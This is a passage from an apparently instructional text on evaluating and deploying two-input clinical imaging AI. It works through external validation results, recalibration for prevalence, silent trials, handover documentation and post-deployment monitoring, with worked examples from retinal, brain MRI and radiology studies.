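The formula does not include the cost of the second scan, but it makes that cost easier to judge. In the table, the OCT model is worth 18 more cases per 1,160 patients than the photograph model, after the deduction for false alarms. A clinic that currently takes only photographs would have to do about 64 OCT scans for each extra case. A manager can decide whether that is worth the money, which is hard to do with a gain of 0.10 in AUROC.

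The net benefit calculation needs the prevalence expected in the clinic. Three-quarters of the images in Asare's internal test set showed tumours, so Asare recalculated net benefit at prevalences of 10% and 25%. Net benefit calculated from old records also assumes that doctors would follow the model. In Feng's audit, about 32% of studies with a net benefit curve included a claim that the model would improve care, compared with 6.5% of the others, although none had tested whether it did.

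### What the guidelines ask for

Three sets of guidance apply to a study like this. TRIPOD+AI covers reports on developing and testing prediction models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD checklist to AI. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge a study's risk of bias, and *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* lists its four areas as participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis.

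STARD-AI has 40 items. According to the completed checklist in *AUDIT-AI*, 14 of them are new and four are revised versions of older STARD items. Under one item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should describe the test's intended use and how it fits into the clinic's workflow. Under TRIPOD, they should explain how they arrived at the sample size.

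These requests suit clinical AI in general, and answering them literally can leave out what matters most about paired inputs. Under STARD, a team reports one interval, from the test to the reference standard, but a model with two inputs has three, one between the two scans and one from each scan to the reference standard. A team could also truthfully report a sample of 5,000 patients when only 1,160 of them had both scans. Feng argues that guidance for multimodal models should specify the comparators as well. Until the guidance covers these details, a team can add them itself.

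| General request | What to add for two inputs |
|---|---|
| Intended use and workflow | Who orders the second scan, when it arrives, and what the tool does without it |
| Participants | Numbers with both scans, with only the first and with only the second, and how these groups differ |
| Predictors | The machine and settings for each scan, and the share of unreadable images of each kind |
| Timing | All three intervals, with the order of the scans and any treatment between them |
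| Outcomes | The crosswalk, and whether the reference standard relied on either input |
| Sample size | The number of complete pairs and the number of those with the condition |
| Analysis | A separately trained model for each scan on the same patients, with a confidence interval for the difference |

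## Reading the results from a new hospital

Frozen models rarely get the same scores at the second hospital as they did at the first. The models may have failed on the new patients, but their scores can also rise or fall because the second hospital has different patients, machines or labels. Each of these differences needs a different remedy.

### How often accuracy falls

*Diagnostic performance of deep learning models using ultrasound*, a review from October 2026, pooled models that predict whether breast cancer has reached the lymph nodes in the armpit. Across 1,027 independently evaluated patients, sensitivity was 75% and specificity 89%, but the prediction intervals were wide. A prediction interval gives the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, while a confidence interval describes only the average. A hospital that adopts such a model therefore can't count on 75%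 sensitivity. Some of the spread may come from the labels, because the definitions of an affected node were incomplete.

A 2022 review cited in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 70 of 86 deep-learning algorithms (81%) did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse. The 24% is a better guide to how often the loss matters. Even if nothing differed between sites, about half of the algorithms would score lower on outside data by chance. Teams also tend to pick the version with the best score on their own data, which makes that score slightly too high.

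Performance can still drop sharply on outside data. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a network for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out images from its original source and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. The researchers then removed possible duplicates, including 166 training images, and retrained the network. On the outside images that remained, the AUROC rose from 0.633 to 0.733 in one collection and from 0.627 to 0.678 in the other, although two of the five training runs got worse on each. The AUROC on images from the original source was 0.999 both times, so testing only on those images would have shown no difference between the two versions.

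### Tracing a change to its cause

The team should first check that the change is larger than the margin of error. If it is, each possible cause has its own check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Score the home patients who most resemble the new ones in age, severity and reason for scanning | The home score moves towards the new one |
| Prevalence | Calculate what the new share of diseased patients would do to the predicted risks | The calculation reproduces the calibration error |
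| Scanner and protocol | Split the results by machine and settings, and run each single-scan model | One machine or one kind of scan accounts for the change |
| Label definition | Ask readers from the first hospital to relabel a random sample of the new cases without seeing the existing labels | The score changes although the images and predictions do not |
| Pairing window | Compare only pairs with similar gaps at both hospitals | The difference shrinks |
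| Missing scans | Compare patients with both scans, only the first and only the second | Each group scores about the same at both hospitals |

Suppose the model's AUROC is 0.92 at Anna Berg's clinic and 0.84 at the second hospital. When the team gives more weight to clinic patients who resemble the second hospital's, the clinic's score drops to 0.89, so patient mix explains about 0.03 of the difference. Relabelling the second hospital's cases by the clinic's rules raises its score to 0.88, which explains another 0.04. The remaining 0.01 is too small to interpret, so retraining on the second hospital's images would probably achieve little. Real causes rarely add up this neatly, because they interact. For example, a labelling rule based on exudates misses more cases at a hospital where many swollen eyes have none.

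*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model trained on the development patients to measure how closely each outside patient resembles them. Ordinary validation showed a drop in performance at four of the hospitals. At every hospital, prediction errors were larger for patients who were less like the development group. A drop only among these patients suggests that the tool suits only some of the hospital's patients, while a drop among patients who resemble the development group points towards machines or labels as the cause.

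A team can isolate the scanner's effect by keeping the same patients and labels and varying only the images. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes this for a lung nodule detector, using systematic changes to the CT settings. When a model reads two kinds of scan, testing the single-scan models is a quicker first step. If the photograph model gets worse at the new hospital and the OCT model does not, the team should check the camera first.

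Missing scans can make the tool's overall sensitivity differ between hospitals even when it works equally well at each for patients with the same scans. At Anna's clinic, where half of the patients with edema had both scans, overall sensitivity was 70%. At a hospital where 80% of patients with edema have both, it would be 82%.

### Labels and images that change together

A new hospital often differs in several ways at once, so a change in performance may have more than one cause. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each comparison, they used only the findings that both label sets contained. The first network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose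 from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi.

They suggest cleaner labels as a reason for the rise. Five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas the NIH labels came from software that searched written reports. Random mistakes in test labels pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so this explanation is plausible. But Stanford's labels also came from several radiologists, and the score fell there.

The X-rays also differed in view. All those from Hanoi were taken with the beam passing through the chest from back to front, but 38% of those at NIH were taken from front to back, as hospitals often do for patients too ill to stand. At Stanford, 84% of the X-rays with a recorded view were taken from front to back. Researchers could estimate the effect of the view by scoring only the back-to-front images at NIH, and the effect of the labels by asking several radiologists to relabel a sample of NIH images.

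The AUROC also hid a serious failure. At the cut-off chosen on NIH data, the first network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 cases. Its AUROC for that finding was still above 0.82 because it ranked these patients fairly well, but it gave nearly all of them scores below the cut-off. Studies should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the locked cut-off alongside every AUROC from an outside hospital.

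Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, are a poor way to find errors. In Hanoi, 57% of the first network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half of the alarms with the most confident scores cut that share to 42%, while keeping the half with heat maps most concentrated on the chest cut it only to 50%. At NIH, selecting by heat map slightly raised the share of false alarms.

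### AdaptAD and a score that rose

*AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses a brain MRI to sort people into three groups: normal, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's dementia. The model can also take 132 measurements of brain volume and thickness, which a program called FreeSurfer computes from the same MRI, but the main version doesn't use them. The paper is an example of careful testing, but it can't show how much a second scan would help, because both inputs come from the same scan.

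The team developed the model on 597 ADNI participants. On 12 October 2026 it locked the method by recording digital fingerprints of 71 files. It then ran a single test on 993 participants in OASIS-3, a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease at another institution. The script blocks a second run. All ten methods compared could score 421 of the ADNI participants and 988 of the OASIS-3 participants. The table shows five of the methods. Each figure is the average of three AUROCs, one for each group against the other two.

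| Method | ADNI | OASIS-3, clinical label | OASIS-3, rating-scale label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptAD, MRI only | 0.745 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| AdaptAD with FreeSurfer measurements | 0.732 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| Same type of network, fully retrained | 0.708 | 0.780 | 0.805 |
| FreeSurfer measurements only | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.740 |
| 3-D network trained from scratch | 0.616 | 0.753 | 0.769 |

AdaptAD scored 0.035 higher outside than in development, but so did every other method to some degree, and the weakest gained most. Lepcha and colleagues rightly attribute the shared rise to the cohorts. Their figures allow a rough check. The AUROC for normal against impaired is a weighted average of two others, normal against mild impairment (0.685 in ADNI) and normal against Alzheimer's (0.916). In ADNI, 59% of the impaired people had the mild form, which gives about 0.78. In OASIS-3 only 26% did, so the same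 two figures would give:

$$0.26 \times 0.685 + 0.74 \times 0.916 \approx 0.86$$

The measured value in OASIS-3 was 0.846, with impairment defined by the rating scale. The model recognised impairment no better than its development results predicted for this mix of patients.

Other differences between OASIS-3 and ADNI made the task harder in some ways and easier in others. Alzheimer's patients in OASIS-3 had milder disease, which is harder to recognise, and AdaptAD classified only 42% of them correctly. But the normal participants were on average 5.5 years younger than the Alzheimer's patients, compared with half a year in ADNI, and a model can partly separate such groups by the ordinary effects of age on the brain. Comparing people of similar ages would show how much this helped.

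The two scores also come from slightly different models. For cross-validation in ADNI, the team scored each participant with one of five versions of the method, while in OASIS-3 they averaged all five. Averaging usually helps unstable networks most, which may partly explain why the 3-D network gained 0.137.

It may also help explain why AdaptAD's clearest practical advantage disappeared. AdaptAD adjusts 3.5 million numbers during training, while the fully retrained network adjusts 88 million. In ADNI, AdaptAD led by 0.037 (p = 0.014 after correction for multiple comparisons). In OASIS-3, the difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.011. Training fewer numbers still saves memory and storage, but the outside test gives no reason to expect it to improve accuracy.

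The last two columns of the table separate the effect of labels from that of images. The clinical label combines a doctor's diagnosis with the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale of how much memory and thinking problems affect daily life. The other label uses the rating alone, and this change moves 126 of the 189 Alzheimer's patients into the middle group. AdaptAD's score rose from 0.780 to 0.804 even though the scans and predictions stayed the same and the participants were nearly the same. This increase is two-thirds as large as the one from ADNI to OASIS-3.

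The choice of label also affected which differences between methods were statistically significant. AdaptAD had no significant lead over any other method with the clinical label, but it was significantly better than the FreeSurfer model and all five 3-D methods with the rating scale. The team had specified both labels in advance.

Calibration got worse. For the chance of any impairment, the predicted risks were too high at every level, with an average error of 24 to 27 percentage points in the four models the team examined. Lepcha and colleagues explain this by prevalence, since 48% of ADNI participants were impaired but only 26% of those in OASIS-3. If nothing else changed, the odds for each person should shift by a constant factor:

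$$\frac{0.26/0.74}{0.48/0.52} \approx 0.38$$

A predicted risk of 50%, or odds of 1, should then be about 28%. Prevalence probably doesn't explain all of this large error. If 26% of people were impaired and the predictions were at least 24 points too high on average, the average prediction was about 50% or more. A model that was well calibrated in ADNI should average less than 48% in a healthier group. The calibration step probably contributed, because it gave the three groups equal weight, as if two-thirds of people were impaired. Measuring the same error in ADNI would show how much of it was present before the model was applied to new data.

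The model's AUROC was 0.788 and 0.787 on the two most common scanners and 0.688 on the third. The third scanner was used for only 100 participants, four of whom had mild impairment. One-third of its averaged score therefore depends on how the model ranked those four people, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.559 to 0.811.

Software can also change between hospitals. ADNI used FreeSurfer 6 and OASIS-3 used version 5.3. Among normal participants, typical volume was 5% lower and typical thickness 3% lower in OASIS-3, even though its participants were five years younger. The model that relied only on these measurements improved little when moved to OASIS-3, and Lepcha and colleagues suspect that the change of version is the reason. Running both versions on the same scans would show whether they are right.

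### Outside tests with two separate scans

In *Diagnostic performance and generalizability of deep learning for multiple retinal diseases*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a model that reads the same two kinds of scan as Anna's. It identifies six retinal diseases, including macular edema, as well as healthy eyes. The photograph and OCT scan in each pair were taken on the same day, often by one machine. The team trained the model on 710 pairs from a Beijing hospital and also built a separate model for each kind of scan. The table gives the overall AUROCs.

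| Test set | Pairs | Photograph | OCT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, same machine as training | 255 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.954 |
| Beijing, newer machine | 88 | 0.876 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| Hunan, same newer machine | 91 | 0.913 | 0.962 | 0.978 |
| Guizhou, two other machines | 60 | 0.907 | 0.941 | 0.959 |

The model that used both scans did better at the two outside hospitals than on the original machine in Beijing. The separate OCT and photograph models help explain why. On the newer machine in Beijing, the OCT model's score rose sharply while the photograph model's score fell, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the newer OCT scans are clearer. They also point out that this test set contains no healthy eyes, so the patient mix changed too. Comparing the two Beijing machines on matched diseases would separate the effect of the machine from that of the patient mix.

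The gain from the second scan depends on the disease. For macular edema, using both scans gave an AUROC of 0.975 in Hunan, compared with 0.955 for OCT alone. In Guizhou, OCT alone was slightly ahead (0.984 against 0.974). Neither difference was significant, and Guizhou had only ten eyes with edema. The photograph was more useful for diabetic retinopathy, where adding it to OCT raised the AUROC from 0.930 to 0.973 in Hunan. Based on these results, a clinic that wants to detect only edema has little reason to add photographs to OCT.

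These tests were also easier than routine practice because the team discarded any image that even one reader found unreadable and dropped cases on which the readers could not agree. The readers saw the same images as the model, so the reference standard was not independent of the model's inputs.

Scores were lower on a harder task, predicting whether rectal cancer will spread to the liver within three years. *Explainable multi-modal radiomics for early prediction of liver metastasis in rectal cancer* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that makes this prediction by combining an MRI of the rectal tumour with a CT of the liver, taken no more than a week apart. The researchers trained the model on 237 patients in Shanghai, then tested it on 104 others there and on 90 patients in Shanxi.

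| Model | Shanghai, held-out | Shanxi |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| CT | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| MRI and CT | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Clinical information | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| MRI, CT and clinical information | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The gain from using both scans shrank from 0.09 to 0.03. With 25 cases of spread among the 90 patients in Shanxi, the confidence interval for the combined scans runs from 0.61 to 0.85, so the test can't show whether a small gain is real.

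The clinical model's drop in performance is easier to trace. About 28% of patients developed liver metastases at both hospitals, so prevalence can't be the cause. One of the model's inputs, a blood marker called CEA, was almost useless in Shanxi, where it was high in 32% of patients whose cancer spread and 31% of the others. In the held-out Shanghai group, the figures were 70% and 41%. Treatment also differed, since all the Shanxi patients had surgery alone, compared with about a quarter of those in Shanghai. Testing the model separately on Shanghai's surgery-only patients would show whether treatment explains the drop.

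A news summary can make the breast study's result look better than it is. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preoperative Prediction of Axillary Lymph Node Metastasis in Patients With Breast Cancer*, combined ultrasound, MRI and clinical information from 465 women, then tested the model on 123 women outside that group. All the women had both scans before surgery, but the abstract does not give the time between them. The AUROC in the external test was 0.809, with a confidence interval from 0.723 to 0.895. Hall (2024), in *Can Multimodal AI Enhance Prediction of Axillary Lymph Node Metastasis*, gives 0.705 for ultrasound alone and 0.709 for MRI alone. We can't attribute the whole gain of 0.10 to the second scan, because the combined model also used clinical information.

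Hall's percentages imply that 47 women had cancer in their lymph nodes and 76 did not. The combined model found 30 of the 47, MRI alone found 29 and ultrasound alone found 28. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Hall also reports that 79% of the women flagged by the combined model had affected nodes, but the counts give 30 of 41, or 73%. The 79% matches the share of women with a negative result whose nodes were clear (65 of 82). The researchers suggest that women with a negative result could avoid surgery to check their nodes, but in this test 17 of those 82 women, about one in five, had cancer in their nodes.

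### Why one outside site is not enough

Testing at one outside site can expose a failure, as either tuberculosis collection did, but it can't establish that a model works in general. If Chapagai and colleagues had tested only on data from Hanoi, they would have reported that their networks improved at new hospitals. With only the Stanford data, they would have reported that the networks got worse.

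Suppose a team picks hospitals at random and the model either passes or fails at each. Using a one-sided 95% limit, one pass is compatible with failure at up to 95% of hospitals. The limit falls to 63% after three passes out of three and 26% after ten out of ten. These limits may be too low in practice, because real test sites are rarely random and are often partners with similar equipment and an interest in research.

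Whether a model passes also depends on the measure used. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model trained on 18,471 prostate MRI scans and how Saha and colleagues tested it on three outside groups. The AUROCs were similar, at 0.86 in 476 men with suspected cancer, and 0.89 and 0.84 in screening groups of 1,108 and 390 men. But at a cut-off that favoured specificity, the model's effect on biopsies differed greatly between the two screening groups. In the larger one, which had the highest AUROC, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists did but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller one, it found a similar number of cancers with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

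A report should therefore give each site's results separately, along with an estimate of what the next site might see. With results from $k$ sites, an average of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, a simple 95% prediction interval is:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of sites and is 4.30 for three. The prostate model's AUROCs average 0.863, with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the interval for a fourth site runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. The interval is wide mainly because three sites are too few to estimate well how much AUROC varies between sites. Ten sites with the same average and standard deviation would narrow it to between 0.80 and 0.92. A standard deviation can't be calculated from one site.

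For a model with two inputs, the choice of sites matters as much as their number. Testing at three hospitals with the same camera and OCT machine covers different patients but only one combination of equipment. The team should look for sites that differ in their cameras, their OCT machines, who gets the second scan and how long patients wait for it, and list these details beside every score. A hospital considering the tool can then look up the score from the site most like itself, which may be more useful than the average.

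## Handing the tool over to another site

Suppose Anna Berg's clinic gives its edema tool to Northfield, an invented small hospital that photographs 2,000 patients with diabetes a year. All the test results so far come from other hospitals. Northfield needs to check whether its patients, machines and routines meet the conditions under which the tool worked, so the clinic first has to write those conditions down.

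### What the receiving site needs in writing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that a device's labelling include the inputs, the compatible machines and scanning protocols, the test results by site and equipment, the available cut-offs and all known limitations. It also recommends defining terms that can have two meanings. The FDA's example is a data field named "sex", which may record sex at birth in one system and self-reported sex in another. The labelling should define "macular edema" for the same reason.

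The list is incomplete for tools with two inputs. It includes the manufacturer's explanation of how a lost input affects the device, but only if the loss could prevent it from giving a result. Anna's tool still gives a result without the OCT scan, but a worse one, so its users need that explanation at least as much. The list also omits the order of the scans and the time between them. A handover document for the tool could look like this.

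| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patients and decision | Adults with diabetes at their yearly photograph; refer within a month at a risk of 10% or more |
| Machines and files | Each tested camera and OCT machine, with its software version, settings and file format |
| Order and window | OCT on the day of the photograph or up to 30 days before it, with no eye treatment in between |
| Label | Swelling at the centre of the macula, for each eye, with the thickness cut-off and how to measure it |
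| Sensitivity with both scans | 90% at Anna's clinic and 90% at the second hospital |
| Sensitivity with the photograph only | 50% at Anna's clinic; not tested elsewhere |
| Known failures | Misses mild swelling without exudates when there is no OCT scan |
| Version and contact | Model version, date of last test, and the person who answers questions |

Someone should check the document against the software. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe a free platform that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models. A model on the platform can't show results to clinicians until it has a "model facts" label, which covers its intended use, performance by subgroup, failure modes and calibration. The team audited its models and found one label that named the wrong modality and several models with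 missing files.

### Counting pairs and checking files

Northfield first counts the patients who have both scans in the right order and within the window. Of the 2,000 patients it photographed last year, 620 have an OCT scan on record, 410 have one in the 30 days up to the photograph, and 380 (19%) have two readable images of the same eye. For the other 81%, the tool would use the photograph alone.

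The number of patients with a pair affects how many cases the tool would find at Northfield. Suppose 38 of the 380 patients with a pair have edema, and so do 49 of the other 1,620. With the sensitivities in the handover document, the tool would find about 59 of those 87 cases, or 67%. If Northfield can't arrange more OCT scans, it may do better with a good photograph model.

The next step is to check every incoming image automatically. Software can confirm that the patient number and eye side match, that the dates are in order, and that the file has the expected format, size and colours. It can also reject blurred or badly framed images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes such tools for chest X-rays, built with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Northfield needs one set of checks for photographs, another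 for OCT scans and a third for the pair, because two good images can still show different eyes.

The hospital should also confirm that the installed software produces the same predictions as the original. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of the library that runs their networks processed images differently and produced inconsistent results. They now send ten benchmark examinations with each model, and the receiving hospital has to reproduce the known predictions before proceeding. For Anna's tool, the ten should include a patient with only a photograph and a pair in which one image is labelled as the left eye and the other as the right, which the software ought to reject.

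### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the unchanged tool on current patients but hides the results from clinicians, so the tool cannot affect care. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a survey that found 75 of them across 16 countries. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, the same survey found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers report them.

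A silent trial can show things that old records can't. Both scans are already in the archive when a model is tested on old records, but on a working day the OCT scan may reach the server two hours after the nurse has decided whom to refer. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring data availability, missing inputs, delay, calibration and the number of patients the model wasn't built for. For a tool with two inputs, Northfield should also record which scans were available when the nurse decided.

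*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can fail badly even at the hospital that built it. The study's model reads two ultrasound views of a child's swollen kidney and predicts whether the child will need surgery for a blockage. Both views come from one examination, but the same failure could affect either input of a two-scan tool.

| | Original test | Silent trial 1, as built | Silent trial 1, files fixed | Silent trial 2, retrained |
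|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Specificity | 69% | 0% | 26% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, so the team suspected that a change in the children's ages or in the side of the affected kidney was the cause. Giving the model each child's age and affected side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them brought the AUROC back to 0.84.

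The fix came from studying the first trial's patients, so the results for those patients after the fix are slightly inflated. The second trial used new patients, but by then the team had also added the first trial's patients to the training data, so we can't tell how much the file format contributed to the final 0.92.

The cut-off didn't transfer well either. The team had chosen it to give a sensitivity of 90%, but in the second trial it gave 99%. The model flagged about 74 of the 75 kidneys with a blockage, but also roughly 300 of the 636 without one. A higher cut-off would probably have spared many of those children a false alarm while missing only a few more blockages.

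### Comparing with a local reference standard

After the silent trial produces predictions, Northfield needs correct labels for the same patients. Readers who haven't seen the predictions should apply the definition in the handover document, even if the hospital normally uses another one. Otherwise the test mixes the tool's errors with differences in labeling. Northfield can have a specialist examine all 380 patients who have both scans, plus a random sample of those who have only a photograph.

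The timing of the reference test matters too. Kadoury and colleagues describe CathEF, a model that estimates the heart's ejection fraction from X-ray video of its arteries. In 207 patients at two Canadian heart centres, it detected an ejection fraction of 50% or less with an AUROC of 0.84. The team accepted any echocardiogram within seven days of the X-ray as the reference, but the model performed worse when the echocardiogram came more than two days later. These patients had just had a heart attack or similar emergency, and their heart function can change within days. A hospital that does the reference test late could therefore mistake a change in the heart for an error by the model.

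### Adjusting the predicted risks

In Anna's paired group, 30% of patients had edema. At Northfield, 10% do. If nothing else differs, every patient's predicted odds shift by a constant factor, as in the AdaptAD example:

$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.30/0.70} \approx 0.259$$

A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1. The corrected odds are 0.259, so the corrected risk is 0.259 / 1.259, or about 21%.

| Predicted risk | Odds | Corrected odds | Corrected risk |
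|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.029 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.429 | 0.111 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.259 | 21% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.037 | 51% |

The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes who gets a referral. If Northfield used the uncorrected predictions and referred everyone above 10%, it would refer people with a true risk as low as 3%. To refer at a true risk of 10%, it can either correct the predictions or move the cut-off on the uncorrected output to 30%, but doing both would apply the correction twice.

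"Nothing else differs" is a strong condition. It means that eyes with edema look the same at both hospitals, and so do eyes without it. Northfield may have milder cases, a different OCT machine or a stricter definition of edema, and the formula doesn't account for any of these.

The correction can also make accurate predictions wrong. Suppose edema is rarer at Northfield only because its doctors order OCT for more patients with clear photographs. The model already assigns these patients a low risk based on their photographs. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% then has a true risk of 50%, and lowering the prediction to 21% would understate that risk.

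The hospital can use data from local patients to determine which case applies. If about 21 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk near 50% have edema, the formula fits. If about 50 do, the hospital should leave the predictions unchanged. If the formula fits, the calibration equation given earlier should also have a slope near 1 and an intercept near −1.35, the logarithm of 0.259. Data from Northfield's 380 patients give the slope only to within about 0.3, so this test will detect a large departure from 1 but not a small one.

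The new prevalence is uncertain as well. With 38 cases in 380 patients, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 13%, so recalibration could change a predicted risk of 50% to anything from 16% to 27%. Prevalence can also change over time. In the kidney study, 11% of the kidneys in the training data had a blockage, compared with 26% in the first silent trial and 11% in the second. A team that had recalibrated to the first trial would have multiplied all the predicted odds by about 2.7 and soon had to undo the change.

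Northfield should check calibration separately for patients with both scans and those with only a photograph. If both sets of predictions are well calibrated, the same 10% threshold works for both, because a 10% risk justifies a referral whichever scans were used to estimate it.

### Who acts on the result

A correct prediction is useless if nobody reads it. Northfield has to name the person who checks the results each day, a deputy, and the doctor who decides on difficult cases. It also needs a rule for missing and unusable scans. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of brain MRI models, recommends setting such a rule in advance. Here is one that would suit Northfield:

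| What the tool has | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both scans, within the window | A nurse books a referral if the risk is 10% or more |
| Photograph only | The result carries the words "photograph only"; the nurse refers at 10% or more and orders OCT at 5% to 10% |
| OCT scan only, or an unreadable photograph | The nurse repeats the photograph |
| Scans with conflicting names, dates or eye sides | The tool gives no result, and staff check the records |
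| No result by the end of the day | A person grades the scans, as before |

The last row is there to keep busy staff from taking a blank field for a normal result, which is an easy and dangerous mistake. On the PACS-AI platform, the worklist shows the reason whenever a model did not run.

### Results from a live rollout

In PACS-AI, three models that read heart angiograms (X-ray videos of the arteries) processed 413 studies at the Montreal Heart Institute between 6 June and 22 July 2026. The platform started 607 jobs, one for each combination of study and model. Of these, 515 finished and 92 (15%) failed, all because the files the platform retrieved contained no images of the kind the model needed.

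These models need only one kind of examination. If a model needed two, and each input failed this often and independently, 28% of jobs would lack at least one input.

Clinicians at the institute rated 638 results over 13 weeks, and 78% of the ratings were positive. Among the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding, 33 for a disputed measurement and 19 for the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. The ratings cover only 15% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged and disputed cases, so 78% is not an estimate of accuracy. Clinicians consulted a result in about 50 procedures a month at first and about 110 a month after six months.

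The evidence for accuracy is thinner. DeepRV, which looks for weakness in the right side of the heart, had an AUROC of 0.83 in 82 patients with a severe heart attack. The same paper lists an AUROC of 0.65 for that type of heart attack among the model's limitations, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform at another hospital. Only two of the six hospitals run the models on current patients, while the other four mainly study old records. The usage figures all come from Montreal, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when the models are used.

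Kadoury and colleagues conclude that model accuracy was rarely the limiting factor. It was harder to connect each hospital's network and archive, provide a powerful enough computer and get clinicians to give feedback.

### Monitoring, and when to stop

A tool that passes its local test can still fail later, and some failures show up much sooner than others. Northfield could monitor five things.

| Measure | Usual value | Reason to investigate |
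|---|---|---|
| Patients with a usable pair, monthly | 19% | Below 10% or above 28% |
| Median gap between the scans, monthly | 6 days | Above 14 days |
| Average risk from each single-scan model, monthly | Stable | One changes and the other does not |
| Observed cases divided by expected cases, yearly | 1.0 | Below 0.74 or above 1.35 |
| Results that doctors override, monthly | 8% | The rate doubles, or one reason keeps recurring |

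The limits in the first row are three standard errors either side of 19%, calculated for the 167 patients Northfield photographs each month, so a healthy system would rarely cross them by chance. The limits for calibration are wide because the hospital sees only about 38 cases a year among patients with both scans. Even after a year, the hospital can't tell a well-calibrated tool from one whose predicted risks are 20% too low. Checks on the inputs are therefore the more useful early warning at a small hospital, although they can't show whether the predictions are right.

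Many things can break a pair without producing an error message. A new OCT machine changes one input while the photographs stay the same, which is why the third row compares the single-scan models. A move to a new image archive may drop the tag for left or right. If the OCT clinic runs once a month instead of every week, more scans fall outside the window, and the tool relies on photographs more often. A change in the annotation scheme alters the labels. If Northfield raises its thickness cut-off for edema from 250 to 300 microns, it will record fewer cases, and a tool that hasn't changed will appear to overestimate the risk.

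Once the tool is in use, its accuracy also becomes harder to measure. Doctors examine the patients it flags, so they find its false alarms, but a patient with a low predicted risk may not see a specialist for a year. To measure missed cases, the hospital must also examine some patients whom the tool did not flag. Choosing ten of them at random each month would give a sample of 120 a year. If the tool normally misses edema in 2% of unflagged patients, that sample should contain two or three cases, and a dozen would be a clear warning.

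Overrides are harder to interpret, because doctors may be wrong to reject a result, and doctors who have stopped reading the results won't override any. The reasons doctors record for overriding the tool are more informative than the override rate.

Before the hospital starts using the tool, it should decide what would make it stop. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* recommends setting the levels of drift, bias or calibration failure at which a clinic will withdraw a tool. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that each stage of a rollout needs named clinical and technical owners and a procedure for going back to the previous system. Northfield should stop the tool the same day if a result is attached to the wrong patient or eye, or if the tool's software changes without notice. For a slower problem, such as a drop in usable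 pairs, staff could return the tool to silent running while they look for the cause. Under a similar rule in PACS-AI, a model whose performance differs too much between patient groups goes through silent testing again, and the hospital goes back to the earlier version if the problem persists.

Little is known about how well hospitals do this in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for owners, reporting channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire them.

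### Whether every hospital must test for itself

One view is that good results at several varied hospitals should be enough to hand the tool over to another. Regulators work roughly this way, authorising a device for a whole market rather than for one hospital at a time. This approach also spares hospitals from repeating the same work.

Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that accuracy depends on both the model and the hospital. They compare this to antibiotic resistance. Doctors don't assume that drugs that work at one hospital will work at another, so each hospital keeps a table of local resistance. Awais and Rehman want a similar table for every AI tool, broken down by scanner, protocol and patient group. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also see a major gap in local evidence of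 performance, fairness and safety.
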